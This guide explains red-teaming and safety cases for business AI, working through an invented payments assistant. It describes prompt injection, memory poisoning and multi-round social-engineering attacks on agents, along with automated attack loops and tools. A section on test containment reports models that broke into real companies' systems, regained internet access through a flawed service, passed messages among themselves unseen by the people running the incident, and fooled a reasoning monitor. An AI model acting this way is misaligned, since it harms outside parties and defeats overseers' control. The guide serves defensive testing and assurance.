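# Red-teaming and safety cases as assurance for business AI systems

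## What red-teaming and safety cases are, and what they are used to show

Red-teaming tests a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an attacker or a careless user might. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Both practices predate modern AI. Red-teaming began in military war games and reached AI through computer security, while safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. Businesses that adopt AI now sometimes commission this work themselves and sometimes receive the documents from a supplier. A successful attack shows a business something that can go wrong, and a safety case gives the reasons the system is still fit to run, given everything the business knows.

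### The model and the application

A model is the trained AI on its own, such as a large language model that a company accesses through a supplier's interface. An application is the whole deployed system, which consists of the model, its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and filters, and the people around it. An agent is an application that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as sending email or making payments. The supplier is the company that provides the model or the application. The deployer is the business that uses the application, which it may or may not have built.

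A hypothetical payments assistant reads 40,000 supplier emails a month, searches the company's contracts and drafts payments. Payments under £1,000 go out automatically, and a clerk approves the rest. Suppose the model's vendor tested it at length and found that it nearly always refuses to help with fraud. Those tests did not cover this company's mailbox, contract archive, payment permissions or clerk. If the assistant accepts new bank details from any email that looks right, money will go to the wrong people, however well the model behaves in conversation. The £1,000 limit also applies only to each automatic payment, not to their total, so twenty payments of £900 would go out without human review.

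Long before language models, safety engineers argued that safety emerges from a whole system, never from a single component, and that engineers have to control it at that level. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes this point from the engineer Nancy Leveson. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, applies it by treating safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness (the software that connects it to its tools) in a particular environment.

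*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields and found cases where a model refused a harmful request in text but still attempted the forbidden tool call. There were 219 such cases even when the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives its model, stressed safety. The wording of that prompt shifted results by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Deployers usually write the system prompt, so a good part of this safety depended on them.

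*RAIL Guard* (2026) later found almost no such mismatch, with agents refusing in text but taking the forbidden action in only 0.1% of cases. Newer models, more clear-cut scenarios or a narrower definition may explain the difference. But the agents still made unsafe tool calls at a baseline rate of 10.6%, without refusing first. The mismatch between what agents say and what they do may be shrinking, but a business still has to test what they do.

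Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two very common kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its rules forbid. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that the model follows after the application reads them in material such as an email or a web page, where they were hidden. For example, an invoice email might end with white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads it to finish its summary with the word "pineapple". If the payments assistant's summary ends in "pineapple", a stranger has influenced its output without anyone at the company typing anything improper. Anyone who can email the assistant can try this, so injection is the larger worry for this assistant.

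### Red-teaming, from war games to AI

The term "red-teaming" goes back to the Prussian army. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recount that in 1812 the army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union.

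Computer security took up the practice in the late 1960s, when "tiger teams" formed to attack computer systems, and most of those systems failed quickly, according to Infosec Institute's *The history of penetration testing*. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson argued against relying on tiger teams to make systems secure. His reason, according to SEL's *Seminal Papers in Cybersecurity*, was that security added after the design has little chance of working. The same objection applies to AI. In *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) of RAND called the techniques of the day "quite primitive" because they relied mostly on people searching system source material by hand. The US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems in the 1980s.

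The military continued to use "red teaming" for more than break-ins. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the Defense Science Board (2003) advised the Pentagon that red teams are defined by deliberately challenging the plans and assumptions of the organisation that sets them up. A red team might play the adversary, act as devil's advocate or offer independent judgement. The board called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

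AI red-teaming kept mainly the role of adversary from earlier red-teaming. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and his co-authors argue that the practice lost some of its scope in the move to AI, because testers now look for flaws in models and neglect the systems and organisations around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) likewise urges AI red teams to test the parts of a system that are not AI. This criticism is nearly decisive for a deployer, because it can rarely change the model but can change the permissions, the mail filter and the approval rule. An attacker will use whichever of these is weakest.

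A red team works from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what access they have, and how much effort they can put in. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each attack succeeded. Red teams used to mostly describe the weaknesses they found and how they exploited them. Increasingly, they report an attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved given a stated number of tries per goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons between these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

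*Organization Matters* (2025) describes the lines between red-teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred, and many people use "red-teaming" and "penetration testing" interchangeably. A buyer still benefits from asking which activity a supplier means, because the results support different conclusions.

| Activity | What the testers do | Invented example: the payments assistant |
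|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run a fixed set of tasks and score the answers, so that models can be compared | The supplier reports the model's score on a standard set of fraud requests |
| Penetration test | Try to break into computers and networks within an agreed scope | Testers try to reach the payment server with a stolen password |
| Audit | Check a system and its records against stated criteria | An auditor checks that a clerk approved every payment of £1,000 or more |
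| Red-teaming | Pursue an attacker's goal by any route that the threat model allows | Testers try to get £900 into an account of their own by sending emails |

Microsoft, whose AI red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products since 2018, similarly distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking on the grounds that red-teaming probes end-to-end systems as well as individual models. A benchmark also covers only what its designers thought to include. Penetration testing is harder to distinguish from red-teaming. The computer scientist Matt Bishop insists that a good penetration test also starts from a detailed analysis of threats and likely attackers. Where testers do that, the two practices differ mostly in scope.

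### Safety cases, from reactors to software

The most cited definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. The version quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) requires an argument that justifies calling a system "acceptably safe" for one particular use in one particular setting. Every safety case contains claims, evidence, and the argument connecting them. It has to show that the operator has found the system's hazards (conditions that could lead to harm), has put controls in place, and keeps checking that the controls work.

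Accidents drove the spread of safety cases. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to a licensing law in 1959, and historians of the method usually date the first formal safety cases to that law's 1965 revision. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces their later adoption in other industries. The explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 led to a safety-case requirement for the offshore industry, and defence procurement followed in 1996. On the railways, a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a derailment at Clapham in 1988 helped lead to the 1994 regulations, but privatisation also mattered because the regulations had to hold together a network that was splitting into many companies. The requirement came later to healthcare and was narrower. By 2016, makers and operators of IT products for the National Health Service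 had to submit a clinical safety case based on the principles of the defence standard.

These requirements reflected a change in how Britain regulates. Regulators used to write detailed technical rules for companies to follow. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show that it has met it. This suits technology that changes faster than rules can, which explains much of the method's appeal for AI, but it also leaves the reviewer without a simple checklist.

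Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin. Sujan and his co-authors found that industries had adopted them because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit, and that no empirical study showed that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. Aircraft certification does not require them, yet civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate. The only benefit a business should expect from the format is that colleagues can check written reasoning, which is still a decent reason to write a safety case.

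### What "acceptably safe" means

"Acceptably safe" is a judgement about a stated use, and British law provides some rules for making it. In a 1949 case over the death of a National Coal Board employee, the courts established that an operator must reduce a risk unless the money or effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators now describe this as reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator may not run a system at all if the risk is too grave, and need take no further action if the risk is small enough. Most of the argument is about risks in between, which are tolerable only if reducing them further is impracticable or grossly expensive.

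People rightly dispute such judgements. British Rail decided not to fit automatic train protection across its network after a cost-benefit analysis suggested that the costs far outweighed the benefits. Critics of this reasoning say it treats some preventable accidents as acceptable.

A failure rate alone cannot show whether the payments assistant is safe enough to use. At 40,000 emails a month, a fault that affects one email in 10,000 will occur about four times a month. Four misfiled invoices would be a nuisance, but four payments to fraudsters may or may not be tolerable, depending on their size and on whether the bank can recover the money. Sending four confidential contracts to outsiders could lose the company a customer. How the assistant is used matters as much as the harm a failure could do. An argument that covers automatic payments under £1,000 to existing suppliers does not support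 a £10,000 limit, or payments to new suppliers. The risk that remains after the safeguards is called the residual risk, and a named person must accept it.

### How the two fit together

Red-teaming provides a safety case with evidence, mostly of failures. Bishop argues that testing can show the presence of flaws but never their absence, and that testers can at most say that the specific flaws they looked for are not there. For AI, even that claim is too strong. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases depend on the same inputs producing the same outputs. A language model, however, may handle an email correctly one day and mishandle an identical one the next.

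A red team's success is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. Suppose the invented company claims that no outside email can cause a payment to an account the company does not already have on file. If the red team uses an email to get £900 into its own account even once, the claim is false. If the team tries for two weeks and fails, the claim gains some support. The amount of support depends on the team's skill, its access and the number of attempts. The bank interface may provide stronger evidence. If it rejects payments to any account not on file, whatever the model produces, engineers can inspect and test that rule directly.

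In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Test flights without a crash are one part of the case for an aircraft's safety. They object to AI safety cases that rest mainly on the developer having found no problems just before release. A system that resists attack can still be unsafe in other ways. For example, a payments assistant could withstand every hostile email and still pay an honest invoice twice. *The Conscience Fallacy* classes the enforcement of a developer's rules as security, which contributes to safety but doesn't establish it.

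### Who produces, reviews and relies on each

A red team may be the deployer's own staff, outside specialists or, if only the model is being tested, the supplier's testers. The Defense Science Board found that red teams fail when they lose their independence from the organisation, or when they are so far from decisions that nobody listens to them. It wanted teams to be independent, accountable and backed by senior management. In the invented company, the red team should therefore report to someone outside the payments project who has the power to delay it. Engineers use the findings to reproduce and fix faults, and whoever writes the safety case uses the findings as evidence.

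Ownership of a safety case is clearer. *Safety cases* (2026), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), makes the organisation with the legal duty both the owner and the main user of the document. The people who will work with the safety case should help prepare it, and it should state its weak points and uncertainties. Independent assessors then challenge it, and a regulator may too. For Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, the first purpose of a safety case was to assure the operators themselves that they had been thorough, and regulatory approval came second.

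His order of priorities suits business AI, where there may be no regulator to ask for a safety case. In the payments example, the finance team and the engineers would write the case together. Internal audit, or an outside assessor with no stake in the launch, would review it. The finance director would use it to decide whether to switch the assistant on, and would sign for the residual risk. The supplier can contribute evidence about its model, but it cannot write this safety case because it has never seen the company's mailbox, contracts or approval rule.

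## Planning a red-team exercise

A red-team exercise is worth paying for when its result could change a decision. In the invented payments company, the finance director has to decide whether the assistant may send payments under £1,000 without a clerk. If the director would allow this whatever the testers found, the company should not pay for the exercise. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry exercises and research papers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that the meaning of "red-teaming" was still unclear. They warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", and offered a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

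The decision also determines when to test. A company choosing between two suppliers needs a quick test before it signs, while a company deciding whether to launch needs a test of the finished application, with its filters and permissions in place.

### Harms first, then attackers

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team first works out what harm a system could do to people in its actual setting, then works backwards to how someone could cause it. Planners often start from a list of known attacks instead. The setting matters because the same model may help with short stories in one product and summarise patient records in another, and the second use carries far more risk. For the payments assistant, the harms that matter are money going to the wrong account, contract terms leaving the company, and suppliers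 being paid twice or not at all. Getting the assistant to write a rude poem matters less, because only the finance team would see it.

Deployers can rank such harms using the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It advises them to list an application's common uses, check which risks apply to each use, and rate those risks by severity and likelihood. Severity rises when the application is connected to other systems. Likelihood rises when outputs trigger actions without human involvement, or when there are too many outputs for anyone to review properly. All three conditions apply to the payments assistant.

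The threat model comes next. Bullwinkel and colleagues record five things for each test: the system, the actor, the methods used, the weakness that let them work and the impact. For the payments assistant, the actor could be a stranger, a genuine supplier or a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox. All three can email the assistant. The supplier also has a contract and a bank account on file, and the criminal can exploit both of these as well as the supplier's trusted address. The criminal deserves most of the testers' time, since a filter that checks only the sender's address would let these emails through.

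The threat model should also include the effort an attack would take. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical aim of security as making an attack cost more than it earns. An attacker is unlikely to spend a month on a single £900 payment, but might do so for twenty of them, worth £18,000.

The actor may also mean no harm. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, and thinks harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it than when someone worked to extract it. Most safety research assumes an attacker, so a plan modeled on it will miss honest mistakes, such as a supplier sending the same invoice twice.

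### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Its review offers eight lessons, illustrated by five cases, that are based on practitioners' judgement rather than measured success rates. They are some of the most useful advice available to a planner because few other teams have tested so many finished products.

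The team found that simple, hand-made attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that the most effective attacks combined weaknesses across a system. One video-processing application used an outdated software component that a malicious file could exploit to reach internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it. A red team that had tested only the AI model would have missed this flaw, because it was in the surrounding software. The team concluded that language models amplify old security risks as well as adding new ones.

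Automation lets a team try many more attacks and repeat them, which matters when the same input can produce different outputs. But the team in the review still relied on people to choose priorities, judge specialist content and notice harms that nobody had defined yet. Harms such as bias were common and hard to measure. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent prompts that didn't mention gender 50 times each and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The review ends by warning that securing AI is never complete.

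Bullwinkel and colleagues write that anyone who feeds untrusted input to a language model must assume that it can produce any output, which should change most red-team plans. If so, a deployer learns little from finding that an email can fool the model, and more from assuming that it has already been fooled and checking what happens next. The payments company could replace the model with a stand-in that obeys the testers, then see which payments the bank interface, the £1,000 rule and the clerk would stop. This test is cheap, and its results will still apply if the company changes the model.

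In April 2025, the team followed the review with a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents. In its case study, an email planted instructions in an email assistant's memory, which later led the assistant to forward internal messages to an attacker. Planners should therefore allow time for delayed effects to appear and clear the application's memory between unrelated tests.

### What the public guidance covers

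IMDA's kit is the most direct guidance for deployers because it covers applications, while much other testing advice covers models. Version 1.0 is voluntary, lists five risks, and draws on a pilot with over 30 companies.

| Risk | What IMDA tells deployers to test | Invented example: the payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Correct answers within the application's subject, and suitable refusals outside it | Does it read the amount and payee correctly? |
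| Bias in decisions | Differences in outcome between groups, and whether changing one attribute changes the result | Does it hold back more invoices from suppliers with foreign names? |
| Undesirable content | What harmful content appears, how often and how easily | Low priority, because only staff see the output |
| Data leakage | What sensitive data comes out, and whether the application also refuses proper requests | Can one supplier learn another's prices? |
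| Adversarial prompts | Resistance to attacks typed by users and to instructions hidden in material the application reads | Can an email change where money goes? |

Testers first examine only the application's outputs. They then test parts such as the filters, the system prompt and the document search, either alone or by removing one at a time. IMDA recommends some testing of parts even when the outputs look good, since an application can reach the right answer from the wrong document. To test how the application handles hidden instructions, the deployer lists every outside source it reads, plants test documents containing instructions there, and makes ordinary requests that cause the application to read them. The application passes if it treats the planted text as data and doesn't follow the instructions.

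The kit has gaps that matter for the payments assistant. IMDA limits "red teaming" to the content an application produces, offers its advice on hidden instructions as a supplement to proper security testing, and leaves agents for future versions. The kit also rates adversarial prompts as less of a concern for an example medical chatbot because the chatbot is internal. That reasoning fails for the payments assistant, which only staff use but anyone can email. A planner should ask whose text can reach the application, since that group is much larger than the people who can log in.

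OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, fills some of these gaps with its list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and includes "excessive agency", which means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Excessive agency has no real equivalent among IMDA's five risks, and it may be the most important entry for an application that can pay people.

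MITRE ATLAS, run by the US research non-profit MITRE, catalogues the stages and methods of attacks on AI. Microsoft's team uses it to label findings where possible, alongside MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. Shared labels make reports easier to compare. A planner can also use ATLAS to spot stages of an attack that nobody intends to test, though it doesn't show which of those stages matter to a particular business.

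The US standards agency NIST organises its *AI Risk Management Framework* around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. IMDA aligns its kit mainly with the measuring part, so NIST adds the surrounding management, including who owns a risk and what they do after measuring it. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before using them in decisions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued in 2024 that AI red-teaming belongs within ordinary software testing and evaluation. A business that already pays for penetration tests can follow this advice by extending its existing contract and reporting process to the assistant, if the contractor knows how to test one.

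A mid-sized deployer could plan from IMDA's kit and check the result against OWASP's list. ATLAS becomes more useful once there are several exercises to compare.

### The system under test, and what testers may see

The plan should record what the team will test: the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, filters, data sources and payment limits. *Mind the GAP* found that the wording of the system prompt alone can change the results a good deal. If engineers rewrite the prompt halfway through, the company will have incomplete tests of two different applications, so it should either freeze the configuration or restart the test when it changes.

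Testers with full knowledge can see the prompt, code and permissions. They waste less time, and they resemble an insider or a patient attacker who has learned how the system works. Testers with no knowledge show what a stranger could achieve in the time available, but they may spend most of a short exercise finding out what the application does. Partial knowledge is useful for imitating a particular attacker, such as a supplier who knows the invoice format and payment dates. Full knowledge is usually the better choice for a launch decision. The main reason to withhold it is to learn whether staff would notice an attack in progress.

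Testers can safely break things in a copy of the application, but the copy may lack the real mail filter, the real permissions or a clerk who is tired at the end of the month. The live application has all of these, but tests on it can affect real money and real suppliers. It is sensible to run nearly all tests on a copy with invented contracts and a dummy bank, then agree on a few harmless live checks for controls that the copy can't reproduce. Testing the clerk's attention is legitimate if a manager has agreed to it and nobody uses the result to punish the clerk.

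### Who should do the testing

Inside testers know how payments really move and can easily repeat a test next month. They may also share the designers' assumptions, or hesitate to embarrass a colleague. Outsiders are freer to report bad news and have seen other systems fail, but they need time to learn how the company's system works, and some will run the same standard attacks on every system.

IMDA matches technical people to adversarial work, subject experts to testing for a defined harm, and a mixture of testers to open-ended exploration. A security specialist knows how to get an instruction past a filter, while an accounts clerk knows what a believable change of bank details looks like and which odd-looking invoices are normal. Ordinary users doing their jobs produce muddled requests that neither would think of. The payments company needs the specialist and the clerk to work together,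 because a convincing fraud takes both kinds of knowledge.

### Success, stopping and reporting

IMDA wants deployers to set the pass mark before testing, so that nobody moves it after seeing the score. They may revise it later if they have evidence and give a written reason. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA proposes "hard gates", which allow no failures in the test. In other cases, deployers may compare the application's results with those of the staff who did the job before, an earlier version of the application or the underlying model.

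Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, though any failure on a high-stakes question still requires investigation. The default makes sense for a public chatbot whose users are mostly harmless. The same pass mark for fraudulent emails would allow one in twenty to succeed.

The team should define a successful attack as an event that someone can check, such as "£900 reached the testers' account in the dummy bank", rather than a judgement that people could dispute, such as "the assistant behaved unsafely". The number of attempts the team needs depends on the failure rate that the company could tolerate.

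No exercise can show that a system is secure, so when to stop depends partly on budget. The company should agree in advance how many days and attempts to allow for each goal. It should continue after the first success, because a second route may need a different repair, but stop at once if a test touches a real person, account or outside system.

Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves the repairs to product teams. This separation keeps testers from assessing their own work, but it works only if the findings reach someone with time to act on them. Engineers need enough detail to reproduce a fault, the person making the launch decision needs to know how it would affect the business, and the supplier needs to know about faults in the model.

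### Keeping the test contained

Test agents with working tools can do real damage. In 2026 models from four AI companies entered outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find hidden text on a fictional network. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing company that built the environments. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.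 The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the activity.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further analysis it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation is the useful lesson for deployers, who can close a network connection but can't retrain the model.

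A company that hires a specialist to run a red-team exercise still needs to check the specialist's test environment. In a test run by Irregular, Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. It also changed those systems, according to an unnamed source cited by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta's spokesperson said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

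OpenAI's case was different because its models broke out. OpenAI had given them no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal service that was connected to the internet, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had been using the service to leave each other messages since May. One team saw signs of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it and let testing resume, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the messages. Within days the agents had regained internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and read 956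 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs but did not run those monitors on these tests. It reported in August that the monitoring system it had by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An agent that is given an impossible task and not allowed to give up will look for another way to complete it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

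A deployer's risk is smaller. These models were running with reduced safeguards and under instructions to attack. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could cut its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a red team's automated attacker also has instructions to attack, and the payments assistant has access to money. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. Adapted for a deployer, and with the year's other failures in mind, they suggest these checks before anyone connects live tools:

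- Try to reach the internet, the real bank and the real mail server from the test environment before every run. Each attempt should fail.
- List every shared service that the environment can reach. If one of them is online, treat the environment as online.
- Use test credentials, and keep the key to the model's interface outside the environment.
- Make sure that invented company names, web addresses and account numbers belong to nobody.
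- State the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "Do not use the internet" remains valid if someone has left a connection open, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false.
- Tell the agent to stop and report when it cannot reach its goal. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, but a deployer hopes that its attack goals are not.
- Monitor actions and network traffic live, with a named person able to end the run. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

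Internet access granted on purpose needs the same care. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 such access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### A one-page plan for the payments assistant

The company, figures and people in this plan are invented.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to allow automatic payments under £1,000 from next month. The finance director decides. |
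| System | A copy of the launch version, with its configuration frozen, a dummy bank, a closed mail system and invented contracts. |
| Attackers | A stranger with an email account, a dishonest supplier, and a criminal using a real supplier's mailbox. |
| Testers | Two outside security specialists and an accounts clerk from another office, all with full knowledge of the system. |
| Attack goal 1 | Get £900 into an account that is not on file. |
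| Attack goal 2 | Get a price from another supplier's contract into anything that leaves the company, including a payment reference. |
| Attack goal 3 | Get £5,000 to one payee in a day without a clerk seeing any of the payments. |
| Failure without an attacker | An honest supplier sends an invoice, then a reminder with the same invoice attached, and the assistant pays both. |
| Pass mark | No successes on the three attack goals. Fewer duplicate payments than the clerks made on comparable invoices last year. |
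| Extra check | Replace the model with a stand-in that obeys the testers, and record which payments the other controls stop. |
| Stopping | After ten working days or the agreed number of attempts per goal. Immediately, if anything reaches a real bank, supplier or mailbox. |
| Findings | Faults go to the engineers the same day, and model faults also go to the supplier. The full record, including failed attacks, goes to the head of risk, who can delay the launch. The finance director receives the results against the pass mark. |

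## Carrying out the attacks and judging the results

Testers can attack an application by hand or with a program, and most exercises benefit from both. Either way, a judge has to decide whether each attempt worked, and a bad judge can distort the result as much as weak attacks can.

### A session by hand

Testers first use the application as its ordinary users would. In the invented payments company, they email a few normal invoices and read the logs to see which fields the assistant copies and which tools it calls. They also read its permissions and find that it can update a supplier's bank details, because suppliers sometimes change banks. They then hypothesize that the assistant will save a new account number if an invoice claims that the finance team has approved the change.

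The first probe is an invoice that tests only this idea. If the assistant ignores the claim, the testers read the log to find out why, then vary one thing at a time, such as the sender, the supposed approver or where the claim appears. Changing several things at once may bring a success sooner, but the testers won't know which change caused it. When an attempt works, they restore the application to its starting state and send the same input again to see how often it works. They also send the invoice without the planted claim to check whether the assistant makes the mistake anyway. They record every attempt as they go, including the failures.

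Refusals often help the attacker. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces one attack round by round on Clawith, a platform for office assistants. The attacker was an automated tool, but a patient person would have worked in much the same way. Posing as an ordinary employee, it asked for figures from a confidential memo about a merger negotiation. The assistant refused and asked for proof of clearance. In the fourth round the attacker supplied a supposed quotation from the project lead giving approval, and the assistant accepted it without checking. In the next round the assistant obtained the memo's contents from another agent and posted all three protected facts in a group chat.

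How much human attackers add depends on what they are compared with. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none. In another competition, described by NIST, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and beat every frontier model tested at least once. But a fixed set of attacks is a weak comparison for hundreds of people. An automated search that adapted to its target also beat two of the defences in Nasr's study more than 95% of the time. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), cites an analysis of 214,271 attempts in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. All three work for Dreadnode, which has its own red-teaming platform,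 and two of them co-wrote that analysis.

The better argument for human testers, suggested by Microsoft's experience, is that they notice harms nobody had defined. An accounts clerk would probably notice if the assistant started paying one supplier after seven days instead of the agreed sixty, but a program that only checks for £900 in the testers' account would not detect it. People also have to check what their tools report. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on computer networks in which people caught some flaws an AI tester missed, but the weaker human testers relied on automated tools without validating the results.

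### The automated loop

An automated attack puts a model in the tester's place. The attacking model proposes an input, the application responds, a judge scores the response, and the score shapes the next attempt:

```
for each attack goal:
    history = empty
    attempt = attacker's first idea for this goal
    repeat for the agreed number of tries:
        restore the application and its data to the starting state
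        deliver the attempt by a route the threat model allows
        log = everything the application does
        score = judge(goal, log)
        add attempt, log and score to history
        if the attack succeeded:
            save the finding
            tell the attacker to look for a different route
        attempt = attacker's next idea, based on goal and history
```

Teams can easily leave out the instruction to look for a different route. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most automated attackers do not aim for a variety of techniques, so a long list of successes may contain the same fault many times. The team also has to decide how many messages each attempt may contain. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that models rank differently when an attacker can hold a conversation instead of sending one message. A criminal can send the payments assistant a follow-up email,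 so its testers should be able to as well.

Improving a failed attack involves working out why it failed and writing a better one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested whether the target agent should do either job. With an outside critic and an outside attacker, attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. When the target explained its own behaviour and a separate attacker used the explanation, the rate rose to 63.2%. When the target also had to write the next attack, the rate fell to 46.2%, partly because the target refused much more often.

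The target is well placed to explain why an attack failed because its session still contains the documents, tool results and reasoning that led to the failure. Removing the reasoning lowered the success rate of later attacks by 6 to 17 percentage points. The method helped more with instructions hidden in outside material than with direct requests, so it suits the payments assistant. After a failed attack, the testers could ask the assistant in the same session why it had not changed the account number, then pass its answer to the attacking model. The method is good for finding faults, but its success rate applies to an unusually well-informed attacker, since a stranger sending emails cannot usually question the assistant in this way.

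Several open-source tools provide the loop or parts of it. Microsoft's PyRIT runs attacks over several messages and scores the results, though its users have to write code. Promptfoo works from configuration files. NVIDIA's garak is a scanner that sends sets of prompts, called probes, and examines the responses with detectors. Users can add their own probes. In *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*, Belio (2026) wrote 15 for an agent and ran 91 prompts against each of three levels of protection.

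Moonshot runs many of the public tests that IMDA recommends alongside its starter kit. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* list 251 prompts for prompt injection, with GPT-4o as the judge, and 276 questions about Singapore. These tests are convenient for comparing models, but the payments company can learn little from them about its invoices. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, similarly warn that a banking chatbot's attack success rate can mislead if the test inputs have nothing to do with banking.

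### When the target can act

Prompt injections can reach an agent through the results of its tool calls as well as through emails and web pages, so testers should plant some in those results too.

An attack on an agent succeeds when the agent takes a harmful action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while sending data out through a tool call. A judge that reads only the answer would miss the leak. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) warns that an agent can access things it shouldn't while producing a correct and harmless answer.

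Testers can often tell from logs whether the harmful action took place. *AgentRedBench* (2026) checks for specific actions, such as the agent sending an email to a particular address, and separately checks whether the agent completed the user's ordinary task. The payments company needs both kinds of check, because an assistant that had stopped paying anyone would get a perfect security score while failing at its ordinary task.

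Automated tools still find only some of the faults in such applications. Zhou and colleagues ran PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Dreadnode's agent on 46 scenarios in ten independently developed applications, three times each. The tools succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of their runs, and at least one tool succeeded in 18 of the scenarios. None succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving a banking assistant, a smart home or a tool for managing servers. The tools were cheap to run. PyRIT averaged about two minutes a run and used less than two cents' worth of tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for.

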